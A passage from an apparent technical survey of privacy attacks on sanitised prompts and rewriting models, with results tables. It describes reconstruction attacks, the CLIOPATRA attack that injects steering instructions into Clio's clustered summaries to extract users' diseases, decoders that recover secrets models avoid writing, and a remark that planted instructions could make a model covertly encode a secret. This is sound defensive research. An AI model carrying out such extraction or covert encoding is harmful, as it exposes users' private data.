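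Differential privacy can hold even when an attacker is 82 per cent sure of the illness. The definition limits how much more likely "migraine" can be under one illness than under another. Here the largest ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which ε = 0.92 allows. Before the attacker reads the letter, the odds of multiple sclerosis against asthma are 2 to 7. The word "migraine" multiplies them by 2.5, giving 5 to 7, and the context word "neurologist" multiplies them by 8, giving 40 to 7. The program added no noise to "neurologist", so the limit does not apply to it. If it had also added noise to that word with the same ε, the word's factor could not exceed 2.5, and the odds would reach at most 12.5 to 7.

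Prior knowledge also makes raw success rates hard to interpret. With these probabilities, an attacker who had never seen the letter would guess asthma and be right 70 per cent of the time.

### How many words the attack recovers

In practice, the attacker must estimate some of these probabilities. Tong and colleagues give the attacker the replacement probabilities and 1,000 sentences of the same kind as the private ones, but none of the private sentences. The attacker estimates Pr(x) by counting the words in this sample, adding a tiny constant so that words missing from the sample don't get a probability of zero. To judge how well a candidate fits the context, the attacker sanitises each sample sentence 100 times and trains BERT to distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones. BERT then scores the ten best candidates for each visible word.

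Earlier attacks used less of this information. One chose the word whose embedding was nearest to the visible word's, which ignores the context and how common each word is. Another masked the visible word and predicted the original from the context alone. A third, Inversion BERT, trained a model to predict the original word from each noisy one.

The tests used film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News), questions paired with encyclopaedia passages (QNLI) and Yelp reviews, in which SanText+ or CusText+ had replaced the sensitive words. On the film reviews, the new attack recovered 50.3 per cent of the words that CusText+ had processed at ε = 4, which is 46.4 per cent more than Inversion BERT, which recovered about 34 per cent.

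Some of these successes are trivial because CusText+ can return the original word. But with a list of 20 words and similarity scores between 0 and 1, it does so at most 28 per cent of the time at ε = 4, so the attack must also have recovered many words that had been replaced.

Context added little in this test, probably because a list of 20 words leaves few alternatives and the neighbouring words were noisy too. The best candidate without context was already right 47.0 per cent of the time. Context mattered more for SanText+, which draws from more than 15,000 words on the same reviews. At ε = 2, context raised the estimated ceiling on an attacker's success by 30 per cent in relative terms. Increasing the SanText+ budget from ε = 2 to ε = 3.2 raised the share of words recovered without context from 18 to 84 per cent.

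The new attack's advantage over older attacks depends on having a suitable sample of text. With 200 sentences instead of 1,000, recovery from CusText+ fell from 50.5 to 47.3 per cent. When Tong and colleagues used film reviews as the sample for attacking encyclopaedia text, the new attack did about as well as the older ones. A provider is likely to have a suitable sample, since it stores many unprotected prompts from other users. At large ε, however, choosing the nearest word works as well as the new attack.

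### Asking a language model for the original

An attacker can also show a language model the noisy text and ask for the original. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) test this with a black-box attacker, who can only send prompts to the model, and a white-box attacker, who can also retrain it. Both know which sanitiser produced the text and the ε it used, and can make their own pairs of original and sanitised text as examples.

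The black-box test used 284 short extracts from Wikipedia. The sanitiser added noise to word embeddings, and a recogniser then listed the names, dates, numbers and similar details that the noise had removed. In the table, "any" is the share of extracts in which the model recovered at least one of these details, and "all" is the average share of these details it recovered.

| Model | ε = 12, any | ε = 12, all | ε = 8, any | ε = 8, all | ε = 4, any | ε = 4, all |
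|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 56.4% | 77.1% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 46.6% | 65.5% | 16.7% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% | 31.6% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 6.0% | 0.6% |

The 56 per cent is a better measure of how much the attack recovered than the 94 per cent that Pang and colleagues lead with. Both figures fall sharply at ε = 4. Each embedding has 50 numbers, so the noise has an average length of about 4 at ε = 12 and 12.5 at ε = 4. The larger noise leaves few useful clues. This ε is not comparable with the ε = 4 for CusText+, because the two methods measure distance differently. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably recover more.

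Much of the recovery probably came from knowledge of public facts. One extract describes the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. The noise changed "59th" to "31st" and "Copenhagen" to "lewisham", but left "eurovision", "song" and "2014" readable. GPT-4 restored the number, the city, the venue and the name of the previous year's winner. Pang and colleagues chose Wikipedia because they assumed the models had been trained on it. No model has been trained on Marta's letter, so a model could not recover her surname this way, although it might guess her illness from the surrounding words.

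The white-box results suggest that a model can recover hidden details without having seen the exact text before. After training on pairs of sanitised and original text, a model with 6.7 billion parameters recovered 19.5 per cent of the hidden details at ε = 12 from Wikipedia passages in its original training data, and 17.5 per cent from passages it had not seen. The unseen passages were also about public subjects, so the test is weak evidence of how much a model could recover from private letters.

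A low recovery rate can also mean that the sanitiser hid very little, because the score counts only details missing from the sanitised text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered at least one detail in only about 31 per cent of the extracts paraphrased by DP-Prompt, but those paraphrases still contained most of the names and dates.

### Running the reconstruction before the attacker does

Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, use a similar attack and then suggest using it as a defence. They sanitise a text, ask a language model to reconstruct the original from the noisy version, and release the reconstruction instead. The prompt includes three examples of sanitised texts with their originals.

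They tested this on Yelp reviews, Enron emails and posts from a mental health forum, using four sanitisers. They gave every text in a collection the same total privacy budget, which was a base ε per word multiplied by the collection's average text length in words. For Yelp reviews, a base of 1 gives a total of 208, which makes the formal guarantee for a whole review practically meaningless.

The main privacy test was whether a classifier could identify a text's author. One classifier was trained on ordinary texts and another on texts processed in the same way as the target. The table shows the better result of the two, since a sensible attacker would use the classifier that produced it. GPT-4o mini wrote the reconstructions. On the original texts, a classifier identified 95.0 per cent of Yelp authors and 38.0 per cent of Enron authors.

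| Text | Sanitiser | Base ε | Noisy text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Noise on embeddings | 1 | 73.5% | 25.6% |
| Yelp | Noise on embeddings | 20 | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Yelp | SanText+ | 1 | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| Enron | Noise on embeddings | 1 | 20.9% | 12.7% |
| Enron | Noise on embeddings | 20 | 33.3% | 31.2% |
| Enron | SanText+ | 2 | 17.5% | 22.2% |
| Enron | 1-Diffractor | 0.1 | 26.6% | 29.2% |

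(1-Diffractor arranges words in a line by similarity and moves each one a random distance along it.)

Reconstruction helped most when the noise was strong. The noisy text then contained few correct clues, so the model generated new, fluent text that also hid the author's style. The two increases on Enron are small, and results varied by four or five points between training runs of the classifiers on the noisy text.

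On Enron, reconstruction clearly helped the less capable attacker, whose classifier was trained only on ordinary emails. With noise added to the embeddings at a base ε of 20, reconstruction doubled this attacker's success rate from 14.7 to 29.5 per cent. The classifier did better because reconstruction made the emails readable again, and so closer to the normal English it was trained on.

A second test measured how easily someone could match a protected text to its original. For each original, the researchers ranked all the protected texts by similarity and noted how far down the list the right one came. On Yelp, with strong noise on the embeddings, reconstruction made matching harder, moving the right text from an average of 34 per cent of the way down the list to 40 per cent. But matching became easier with 1-Diffractor at its strictest setting, where the right text moved from 5.8 to 2.0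 per cent.

These increases do not mean that reconstruction adds private information. By the post-processing rule, the output cannot reveal more than the noisy text, and an attacker who has that text can run the same model. Releasing only the reconstruction therefore cannot help the best possible attacker, but it can save a weaker attacker some work.

This argument holds only if the reconstruction uses nothing private. The three examples in the prompt contain original texts, so if a user takes the examples from their own letters, parts of those letters could appear in the output. If the model is remote, its provider would also receive the letters unprotected. Using invented or public texts as examples avoids both problems.

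Reconstruction can also reduce utility. On the mental health posts, a classifier chose which of four conditions each post concerned. With noise on the embeddings at a base ε of 20, its score fell from 68.5 per cent on the noisy posts to 56.8 per cent on the reconstructed ones. On Yelp, Meisenbacher and colleagues often report a better balance between privacy and utility after reconstruction. But with strong noise, the gain was only in privacy, because the sentiment classifier did no better than calling every review positive, either before or after reconstruction.

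The loss would be worse for a prompt. In one example, strong noise and reconstruction turned an email about a birthday weekend into an account of Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party. If the same happened to Marta's letter, the remote model would answer a request she never made. The method is better suited to releasing a collection of texts for research, because the owner can check in advance whether it helps. Meisenbacher and colleagues recommend starting with a low ε, comparing several models on chosen measures of privacy and utility, and releasing the texts produced by the best one.

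### Choosing a removed value from four options

An attacker who sees a placeholder can guess the original word only from the surrounding text, because a placeholder, unlike a noisy replacement, does not depend on that word. *BodhiPromptShield* tests how much the surrounding text reveals, using the PrivacyLens records of agent tasks. Each question states a sensitive fact from a record with its most revealing value blanked out. A language model reads the protected record and chooses the missing value from four options of the same kind, such as names or amounts. The three wrong options come from other records, and a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time.

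An earlier version of the test asked the attacker to choose among four complete facts, three of them from other records. The attacker was right at least 93 per cent of the time with every protection method, because it only had to recognise which fact matched the record's subject. The current version blanks out one value within the right fact, so matching the subject is no longer enough.

The table shows the results for 1,237 questions and an attacker with 32 billion parameters.

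| Protection | Correct | Value still readable | Correct when the value was not readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Presidio, placeholders | 79.0% | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Imitation of Casper, surrogates | 75.1% | 44.5% | 59.7% |
| Learned detector, placeholders | 65.3% | 15.2% | 64.0% |

The learned detector gives the best protection because it leaves the fewest values readable. But the attacker guesses removed values about equally often whichever detector removed them. The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because each detector removed different values and the attacker therefore had a different set to guess.

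The 64 per cent is probably too high as a measure of what the record reveals. "Not readable" means only that the exact wording was missing, so a record that lost a full name might still contain a nickname. This may be why the attacker scored 82.5 per cent even on unprotected records that never contained the exact value. The question can also help the attacker. If a blank follows "her sister", the attacker can rule out the men's names without reading the record. *BodhiPromptShield* compares the attacker with random guessing. A fairer comparison would subtract the score of a model that sees only the question, as DP-Fusion's token-recovery game does with its candidates.

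The attacker model's size made almost no difference against placeholders. With the learned detector, the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter models' scores differed by 0.3 percentage points on questions where the value was gone. The clues in the text, rather than model size, therefore seem to limit how well an attacker can guess.

With surrogates, however, the largest model scored lower than the middle one, at 48.5 per cent compared with 59.7 per cent. In 25 of its answers it chose none of the four options, usually because it treated the false value in the record as true. In one case it rejected the true address because the record gave a different, invented one. This is better evidence than the three recoveries in Jathanna's trial that surrogates can mislead an attacker. But the same false values also misled the agent meant to help the user.

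### From four options to an open guess

Most attackers do not have a list of four values that is certain to include the right one. Their success rate without such a list depends on how the clues are spread across the questions, and could vary widely even given the 64 per cent rate with the list.

At one extreme, the attacker can answer some questions with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. To score 64 per cent, it must be able to answer 52 per cent with certainty, since 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.64. It would still get those 52 per cent right without a list to choose from.

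At the other extreme, every record contains a weak clue that makes the right value 5.3 times as likely as each wrong one. With four options, the attacker is right 5.3/(5.3 + 3), or 64 per cent, of the time. With 1,000 otherwise equally plausible options, the attacker is right 0.5 per cent of the time. CROSS-MAP's test, which allows up to 50 guesses at each hidden span, falls between guessing without a list and choosing from a short one.

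Jathanna's trial of SurrogateShield used open guessing. The attacker, Claude Haiku, knew that a program had replaced personal details and which types it had replaced, but had no candidates to choose from. It recovered nothing in 196 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 1.9 per cent. The larger Claude Sonnet also recovered nothing in a pilot with 20 queries.

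The two results are compatible because the tests also used different texts and scoring methods. The SurrogateShield queries are short and synthetic, and many contain numbers that nobody could infer, such as a social security number in a request for help with a tax return. The PrivacyLens records are longer accounts of people's circumstances, with more clues to each hidden value. Jathanna counts a recovery only if the answer contains the exact original value, so an attacker who guessed "a disease of the nervous system" for Marta's illness would score nothing.

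Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CACHEPRUNE*, had an attacker guess sensitive words from the harmless words around them, without knowing the order of those words. The attacker recovered 2.2 per cent of the sensitive words exactly, and 6.4 per cent when guesses were scored by meaning.

The right test for Marta's letter depends on the word and the reader. Thousands of surnames would fit [PERSON_1], and nothing in the letter favours Lindqvist, so an open guess is the realistic test for her name. Her illness is easier to guess because "neurologist" narrows it to a fairly short list, and a colleague who has noticed her symptoms may already be choosing between two or three possibilities.

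## What the rewriting model can leak

A rewriter has to read Marta's original letter before it can write a safer one, so anything in the letter can affect the new wording. Private information can leak in four ways. The rewriter may leave a sensitive word in place, or remove the word but state the same fact differently. It may omit the fact but still use wording or details that depend on it. It may also reproduce text about other people that it memorised in training. Searching the new version for the original words detects only the words left in place.

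### Words that stay in the text

*BodhiPromptShield* used Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model, to rewrite texts without their sensitive content. The table shows the share of exact identifiers that remained readable.

| Method | AI4Privacy documents | PrivacyLens agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by the 8B model | 22.1% | 60.3% |
| Presidio | 52.2% | 8.9% |
| Simple list of patterns | 67.4% | 11.8% |

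The model kept about 93 per cent of the harmless text in both collections, so it erred by deleting too little. Ordinary email addresses are common in the agent records. A pattern catches them, but a model has to judge whether each one matters, and it may keep an address because it seems necessary to the record.

This result comes from one small model and one prompt, and rewriters did better in other tests. *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that language models give fewer false alarms than named-entity recognisers, though their performance depends on the model's ability and the prompt's wording. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) extended that benchmark to Malaysian texts, and language models again offered the best balance between privacy and usefulness. The risk of identifying someone from a Malaysian English text processed by OpenAI's Privacy Filter was 18 per cent with easy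 identifiers and 59 per cent with hard ones, such as unusual local formats.

A rewriter can be better than a recogniser overall and still miss an email address that a pattern would have caught. Running the patterns over the rewriter's output takes almost no compute and catches many of these misses.

### Facts restated in other words

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, summarises how people use Claude without showing anyone their chats. It works in four steps:

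1. A small model describes the request in each chat, under an instruction to leave out personally identifiable information.
2. A program groups similar descriptions and discards small groups.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary of each group.
4. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and the system withholds those rated 1 or 2.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own copy of this system. They wrote 100 synthetic medical chats and mixed them with 1,000 real chats on other subjects. Before any attack, they built the copy from each of four model families in turn and checked how often the descriptions from the first step still contained private details:

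| Detail still present | Claude models | Gemma models | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 49% | 39% | 51% | 73% |
| Symptoms | 27% | 42% | 51% | 92% |
| Gender | 53% | 53% | 57% | 63% |
| Age | 22% | 2% | 35% | 44% |

The instruction lists names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses "and so on", so a model that left in a mention of a disease did not clearly violate it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic presents Clio as protecting health details too. A rewriter instructed to "remove personal information" may still leave Marta's illness in the text.

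The attacker in the main test knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of diseases the target might have. The attacker also knows which models the system uses and the minimum size a group must have for the system to keep it. The attacker can add chats to the collection through ordinary user accounts and read the finished summaries, which are public. The added chats resemble the target's so that the program groups them together, and they contain instructions that push the summary towards naming the disease.

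The next table shows how often the attacker named the right disease. Without the summaries, a language model guessing from the age, gender and symptom was right 22 per cent of the time.

| Models in the copy | Attacker searches for disease names | Attacker uses a language model | Searching attacker answers without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% |
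| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% |

The 39 per cent figure therefore comes from testing a system built from Claude models against an attacker who used a language model to read the summaries. For the 71 per cent figure, the system was built from Qwen models and the attacker only searched for words. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, which may explain part of the difference.

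Both figures include lucky guesses, because an attacker who found nothing in the summaries guessed from the age, gender and symptom. The last column excludes these guesses. Against the Claude models, the attacker found a disease in the summaries for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. Against the Qwen models, the attacker found one for 65 and was right about 64 of them.

Using a language model raised the success rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Much of that gain probably comes from restated facts, since a summary may call pyelonephritis a "kidney infection", which a search for the original word would miss. The system's own privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top rating.

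The attack weakens as the collection grows. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease of 26 per cent of targets in a collection of 1,000 chats, 8 per cent in 10,000 and 2 per cent in 100,000. Clio is meant to run on millions of chats. Testers in an outside audit that Anthropic commissioned could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who add their own chats.

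A rewriter on Marta's laptop does not mix her letter with strangers' chats, so the extraction rates are a poor guide to her risk. The 49 per cent figure is more relevant because those leaks happened without an attacker. A small Claude model was asked only to describe a chat and leave out personal information, but it still included the disease about half the time.

### Leaking a number by avoiding it

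A model can also give away a secret it never states. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, and tried to work out the secret from the answers.

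The attacker first chooses many numbers, gives each to the same public model, and collects the answers, then trains a small model, the decoder, to predict the number from the answer. Next, the attacker sends ordinary requests to an assistant that holds an unknown number and runs the decoder on the replies.

The decoder works because models avoid the number they have to protect. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression and measure it as

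S = 1 − P(secret)/P(uniform),

where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length in the answers, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear by chance. For a two-digit secret, chance is 1 in 100. If the model writes the protected number once in every 500 numbers, S is 0.8, and if it never writes it, S is 1.

A number the model avoids completely is easy to notice in a long enough list. In 1,000 random two-digit numbers, any particular number has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent, so a missing number is almost certainly the secret. Simple counting is much slower for four-digit secrets, which have 10,000 possible values. In the best attack, the decoder predicts the first digit, the attacker asks for more numbers that begin with it, and the process repeats for the next digit. By the last digit, only ten numbers fit, so a missing one is easy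 to notice again.

This method recovered 82 per cent of four-digit secrets exactly from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 44 per cent when the attacker did not adapt the requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 23 per cent with adapted requests and 44 per cent without them. The decoders recovered every two-digit secret from both models. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits. These figures are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers tried many requests and several decoders and report the combination that leaked most.

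Across the eight models, those that suppressed their secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically). Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that do not. Among the three leakiest models the correlation was 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with so few models. Opus suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

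A test with several numbers in the same context gives better evidence for suppression. The decoder could recover the number that the instruction told the model to protect, but did no better than chance on the others.

### When a stronger instruction leaks more

If avoidance causes the leak, a more forceful instruction could make it worse. Fairoze and colleagues compared a long formal policy with their standard instruction and a single line that ended "Keep it private." The table shows how often the decoder got each digit of a two-digit secret right, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

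| Model | Formal policy | Standard instruction | One line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

Three of these models leaked more under the formal policy, while Gemini avoided the number almost completely whatever the wording. The test used only ten secrets and a decoder trained on answers to the standard instruction. Some of the low scores in the last column could therefore be due to the decoder not suiting the new answers, rather than to the answers containing no trace of the secret. However, Opus avoided the number only slightly under the one-line instruction, as expected if the suppression explanation is right.

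A user still has reason to include the instruction. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested secrecy instructions on a different kind of secret and found that having none was usually worse.

Each model received a secret word, an instruction not to mention or hint at it, and a request for a short story. A second model saw two stories with different secrets and had to say which one belonged to a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. No story contained its secret word, but the subject often revealed it. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

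| Writer | Told not to hint | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

Scores well below 50 per cent also reveal information. Under the stronger instruction, most models wrote about something so unlike the secret that the guesser kept choosing the other story. For "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at ninety miles an hour. An attacker who knows this can reverse the guesses, and for GPT-5.4 the reversed guesses would be right 91 per cent of the time.

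Guessers with up to 20 attempts named the secret word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction, but in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. With no secrecy instruction, the guesser matched words to stories 97 to 100 per cent of the time for four of the five models tested. For most models, an instruction to hide the word therefore reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

Small models left no such trace. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at chance, while one with 70 billion scored 84 per cent. Gemma scored 59 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 per cent with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to the prompt and write more varied text, so the secret can influence more choices.

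Leakage also depended on the format. Short jokes leaked nothing, because models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Five-paragraph essays leaked only with Llama 4. Each model's 420 comparisons appear to come from 15 stories paired in every combination, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 420 independent trials.

### How far this applies to a rewriter

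The models in both studies were answering requests or writing stories. A rewriter has less freedom because it has to follow the text it is given. In that respect, its task is closer to the essays than to the stories.

The attack on numbers also depends on conditions that a rewritten letter rarely meets. The attacker must know the secret's length, and the model must have an instruction that singles out the secret. Requests for long lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. When the researchers put the secret among other numbers in a file of personal notes, exact recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 38 to 3 per cent for Opus but stayed at about 60 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

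Leakage also grows with the number of texts released. Suppose each text Marta releases multiplies the odds of her true illness over one alternative by 1.1. An attacker who starts at even odds would be only 52 per cent confident after one letter, but 99 per cent confident after fifty independent texts. A rewriter usually releases one version of a text, which limits this leakage. Sending several versions would give up some of that protection.

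The risk is harder to dismiss because a rewriter's prompt often singles out the secret. In the guessing loop of Staab and colleagues, for example, the rewriting model receives a list of the facts it has to hide. The list helps the model find the right words, but models also start to avoid a value when the prompt singles it out.

Traces can also appear in ordinary writing. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 facts from one invented user's profile and had it write routine texts such as work emails. They then used a trained decoder to predict from each text whether a given fact had been in the prompt. It predicted "present" for 64 per cent of the facts that were there and 32 per cent of those that were not. If a fact is equally likely to be present or absent, a prediction of "present" is correct two times in three. That is weak evidence about any one fact, and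 some of it came from facts that the emails stated openly.

In another of their tests, the models answered real users' requests while keeping a single digit secret. Even after the researchers deleted every digit from Opus's answers, a decoder picked the secret digit from ten possibilities 61 per cent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that open-ended writing leaks almost nothing. But the test had only 80 cases, and a single digit is much easier to recover than a longer number.

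The closest evidence about rewriting comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training text unrelated to that trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated texts. They filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. A second model trained on the rest became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the texts expressed dislike of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with a preference for tigers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

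So a faithful paraphrase can carry a trace of something in the rewriter's prompt. But detecting it took a collection of paraphrases written under the same preference, whereas Marta's illness would influence only one letter. The preference was also an instruction to the rewriter rather than a fact in the text.

(An attacker who can plant instructions in something the model reads does not need accidental traces, because those instructions can tell the model to encode the secret in a harmless-looking feature of its answer.)

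One experiment would settle most of this. Researchers could take several thousand letters and insert into each an illness chosen at random from 20 that fit the rest of the letter. A rewriting model would then hide the illness and release one version of each letter. In a control group, a program would blank out the illness before the model read the letter. The researchers would count separately any version that still states or paraphrases the illness, then train a decoder to guess the illness from some of the remaining versions and test it on others.

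The decoder should be right 5 per cent of the time in the control group, so a higher score in the main group would have to come from the rewriter's choices. Reliably distinguishing a score of 7 per cent from 5 per cent would take about 2,200 test letters in each group. Repeating the experiment with several versions per letter, firmer instructions and larger models would show whether the findings about numbers and stories carry over. Thareja and colleagues' token-recovery game is close to this design, but its plain rewriter was told to keep all the information, so the high leak rate mostly reflects facts left in the text.

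Until someone runs such an experiment, leftover words and restated facts deserve more attention than traces. Anyone who opens the log can read a name that the rewriter missed, whereas reading a trace takes a trained decoder and usually many texts. The lack of traces in small models' stories is therefore a poor reason to choose a very small rewriter. The 8-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of the Llama model that leaked nothing, left 60 per cent of identifiers readable.

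### Other people's data

A rewriter can also expose the people whose texts trained it. An early case was ADePT, a 2021 system that compressed a sentence into a list of numbers, added random noise for differential privacy and expanded the result into a new sentence. The original version added too little noise. In *DP-Rewrite*, Igamberdiev, Arnold and Habernal (2022) rebuilt it with the correct amount of noise and still found a leak.

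In one experiment, one copy of the rewriting model was trained on questions about flights and another on commands to a voice assistant. Each copy then rewrote the other's sentences. The copy trained on voice commands turned "what flights leave from phoenix" into "start playing my disney spring", nearly identical to one of its training sentences. The copy trained on flight questions rewrote voice commands badly even without noise. A classifier trained on those rewrites scored 0.18 at identifying the type of command, compared with 0.94 when the rewriter had trained on voice commands.

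The noise could not have prevented this, because it only limits what the output reveals about the input sentence. The training sentences are in the model's weights, which the noise does not change. A rewriter can therefore satisfy differential privacy for Marta and still output someone else's words from its training data.

ADePT was a small network trained on a few thousand sentences, repeated 200 times, which encourages memorisation. Today's general models are trained on far more text, and extracting memorised personal data from them usually takes a prompt close to the original wording. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) found that paraphrasing the attacker's prompt substantially reduced the amount recovered, and that translating it as well reduced the amount further. A new letter from Marta is unlikely to match a memorised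 passage that closely.

The risk is greater if someone trains a rewriter on private records, as a hospital might. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, measured how much models memorise from such records. They generated 5,000 synthetic patient records and added 100 planted patients, each with an invented drug name that appeared nowhere else. Some planted records appeared once and others up to 64 times. After training, they measured how strongly each model predicted the invented drug name when given the rest of that patient's record.

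Training directly on the records leaked the most. Removing identifiers with Privacy Filter first barely helped, because the filter does not mark drug names. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the model. It resisted leakage even with 64 copies of a record, but it made the model worse at predicting medical text.

Zhao and colleagues also had language models rewrite the records before training. In their example, a rewriter told to paraphrase the record while preserving every medical fact kept the patient's name, the address and the invented drug, "Mabsartinib". Telling the rewriter to replace rare details with plausible fictional ones changed all three, and this instruction improved privacy with every rewriter they tried.

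More capable rewriters generally protected the planted patients better, and GPT-5.5 protected them best. More reasoning time did not consistently improve protection. GPT-5.5 is a remote model, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which can run locally, also protected the patients better when given the instruction about rare details.

These figures describe what a model learned from the rewritten records, and someone who reads the records directly might learn more. The replacements are also better suited to training data than to a letter. In the example, "Mabsartinib" became imatinib, a cancer drug, for a patient whose only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay.

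### Reducing the leaks

The most reliable protection is to have a program blank out the marked words before the rewriter sees the text, so that nothing it writes can depend on them. In Thareja and colleagues' test, this more than halved the attacker's correct guesses. However, it does not hide clues such as "neurologist" or words that the detector misses. It also gives the rewriter less information. With [ILLNESS_1] in Marta's letter, the rewriter can still write "a medical condition", but it doesn't have the information to determine whether "long-term" would be true.

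If the rewriter needs to see the secret, a system can limit how much the secret influences the output. DP-Fusion does this for each word of a rewrite. Annamalai and colleagues tested URANIA, which produces summaries like Clio's but with differential privacy. When their attacker named a disease without guessing, it was always right against Clio but right only 15 to 51 per cent of the time against URANIA at ε = 25. At ε = 50, it was right 58 to 100 per cent of the time. The formal guarantee at ε = 25 allows a probability ratio of about 72 billion, so the protection came from the noise in practice rather than from the guarantee. URANIA's summaries also cover fewer of the topics in the chats than Clio's do.

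For a secret from a short, known list, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training the model to write the protected value exactly as often as any other. They did not test this, and they point out that nobody knows how to do it for free text, where the possible secrets cannot be listed. Holtzman and West tried a simpler method, telling the writing model to concentrate on a decoy word. With Llama 4, the guesser's score for the real secret fell from 79 to 51 per cent, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the decoy did not shift the story away from the secret.

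Any protection should be tested with an attacker trained on that particular rewriter. A language model that only reads the output can miss much of the leakage, as Clio's privacy check did. On the emails from the invented profile, such a judge detected 8 per cent of the facts in the prompt, while the trained decoder detected 14 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. DecodeLeak, the audit of jointly written answers, likewise examines what a system sends as well as what its answers say.

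Model judges can still be useful. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to rate the privacy of rewritten records, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the leakage they measured after training. GPT-5.6 compared each rewrite with its original, while Clio's check is given only the summary. An auditor who has the originals should therefore include them in the judge's input.

Training an attacker can be cheap. For two-digit secrets, the decoders stopped improving after 200 to 400 example secrets, and collecting their data took 4,000 requests, which cost $54 with Claude Opus 4.6. The adaptive attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. If the rewriter runs on the user's own machine, the requests take only computing time. The auditor should also train the same decoder on shuffled labels, where it should score at chance, to check that a successful attack does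 not result from a fault in the test.

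## Weighing information removed against usefulness kept

Deleting all the text from a prompt would prevent leaks but also prevent a useful answer, so a leakage test means little without a test of answer quality. Neither test can certify that a text is safe. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that sanitisation can reduce risk "to some (unknown) extent" but cannot be said to preserve privacy, because no formal definition of privacy remains meaningful for ordinary language. Researchers estimate this reduction with several measures, each of which can miss some of the remaining risk.

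| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving strings | Original values still readable in the text | Paraphrases, and clues such as "neurologist" |
| Recovered tokens | Hidden words that an attacker guesses exactly | Near misses that still give the secret away |
| Inferred attributes | Facts that an attacker guesses, such as age | Facts that are not on the tester's list |
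| Re-identification | People whom the remaining details single out | What a reader learns who already knows the writer |
| Proved ε | A limit on what the noisy words can reveal | Words that received no noise |
| Text similarity | Overlap in wording or meaning with a reference text | Whether the answer is right |
| Task accuracy | Correct answers or labels | Correct answers that did not need the text |
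| Helpfulness | A rating of the final answer | Errors that the rater does not notice |

Even counting surviving strings takes judgement. Beskorovainyi's benchmark counts a first name as leaked only if it appears more often in the masked text than it did outside personal data in the original. Otherwise, a letter about a woman called June could be counted as leaking her name just because it is dated "8 June".

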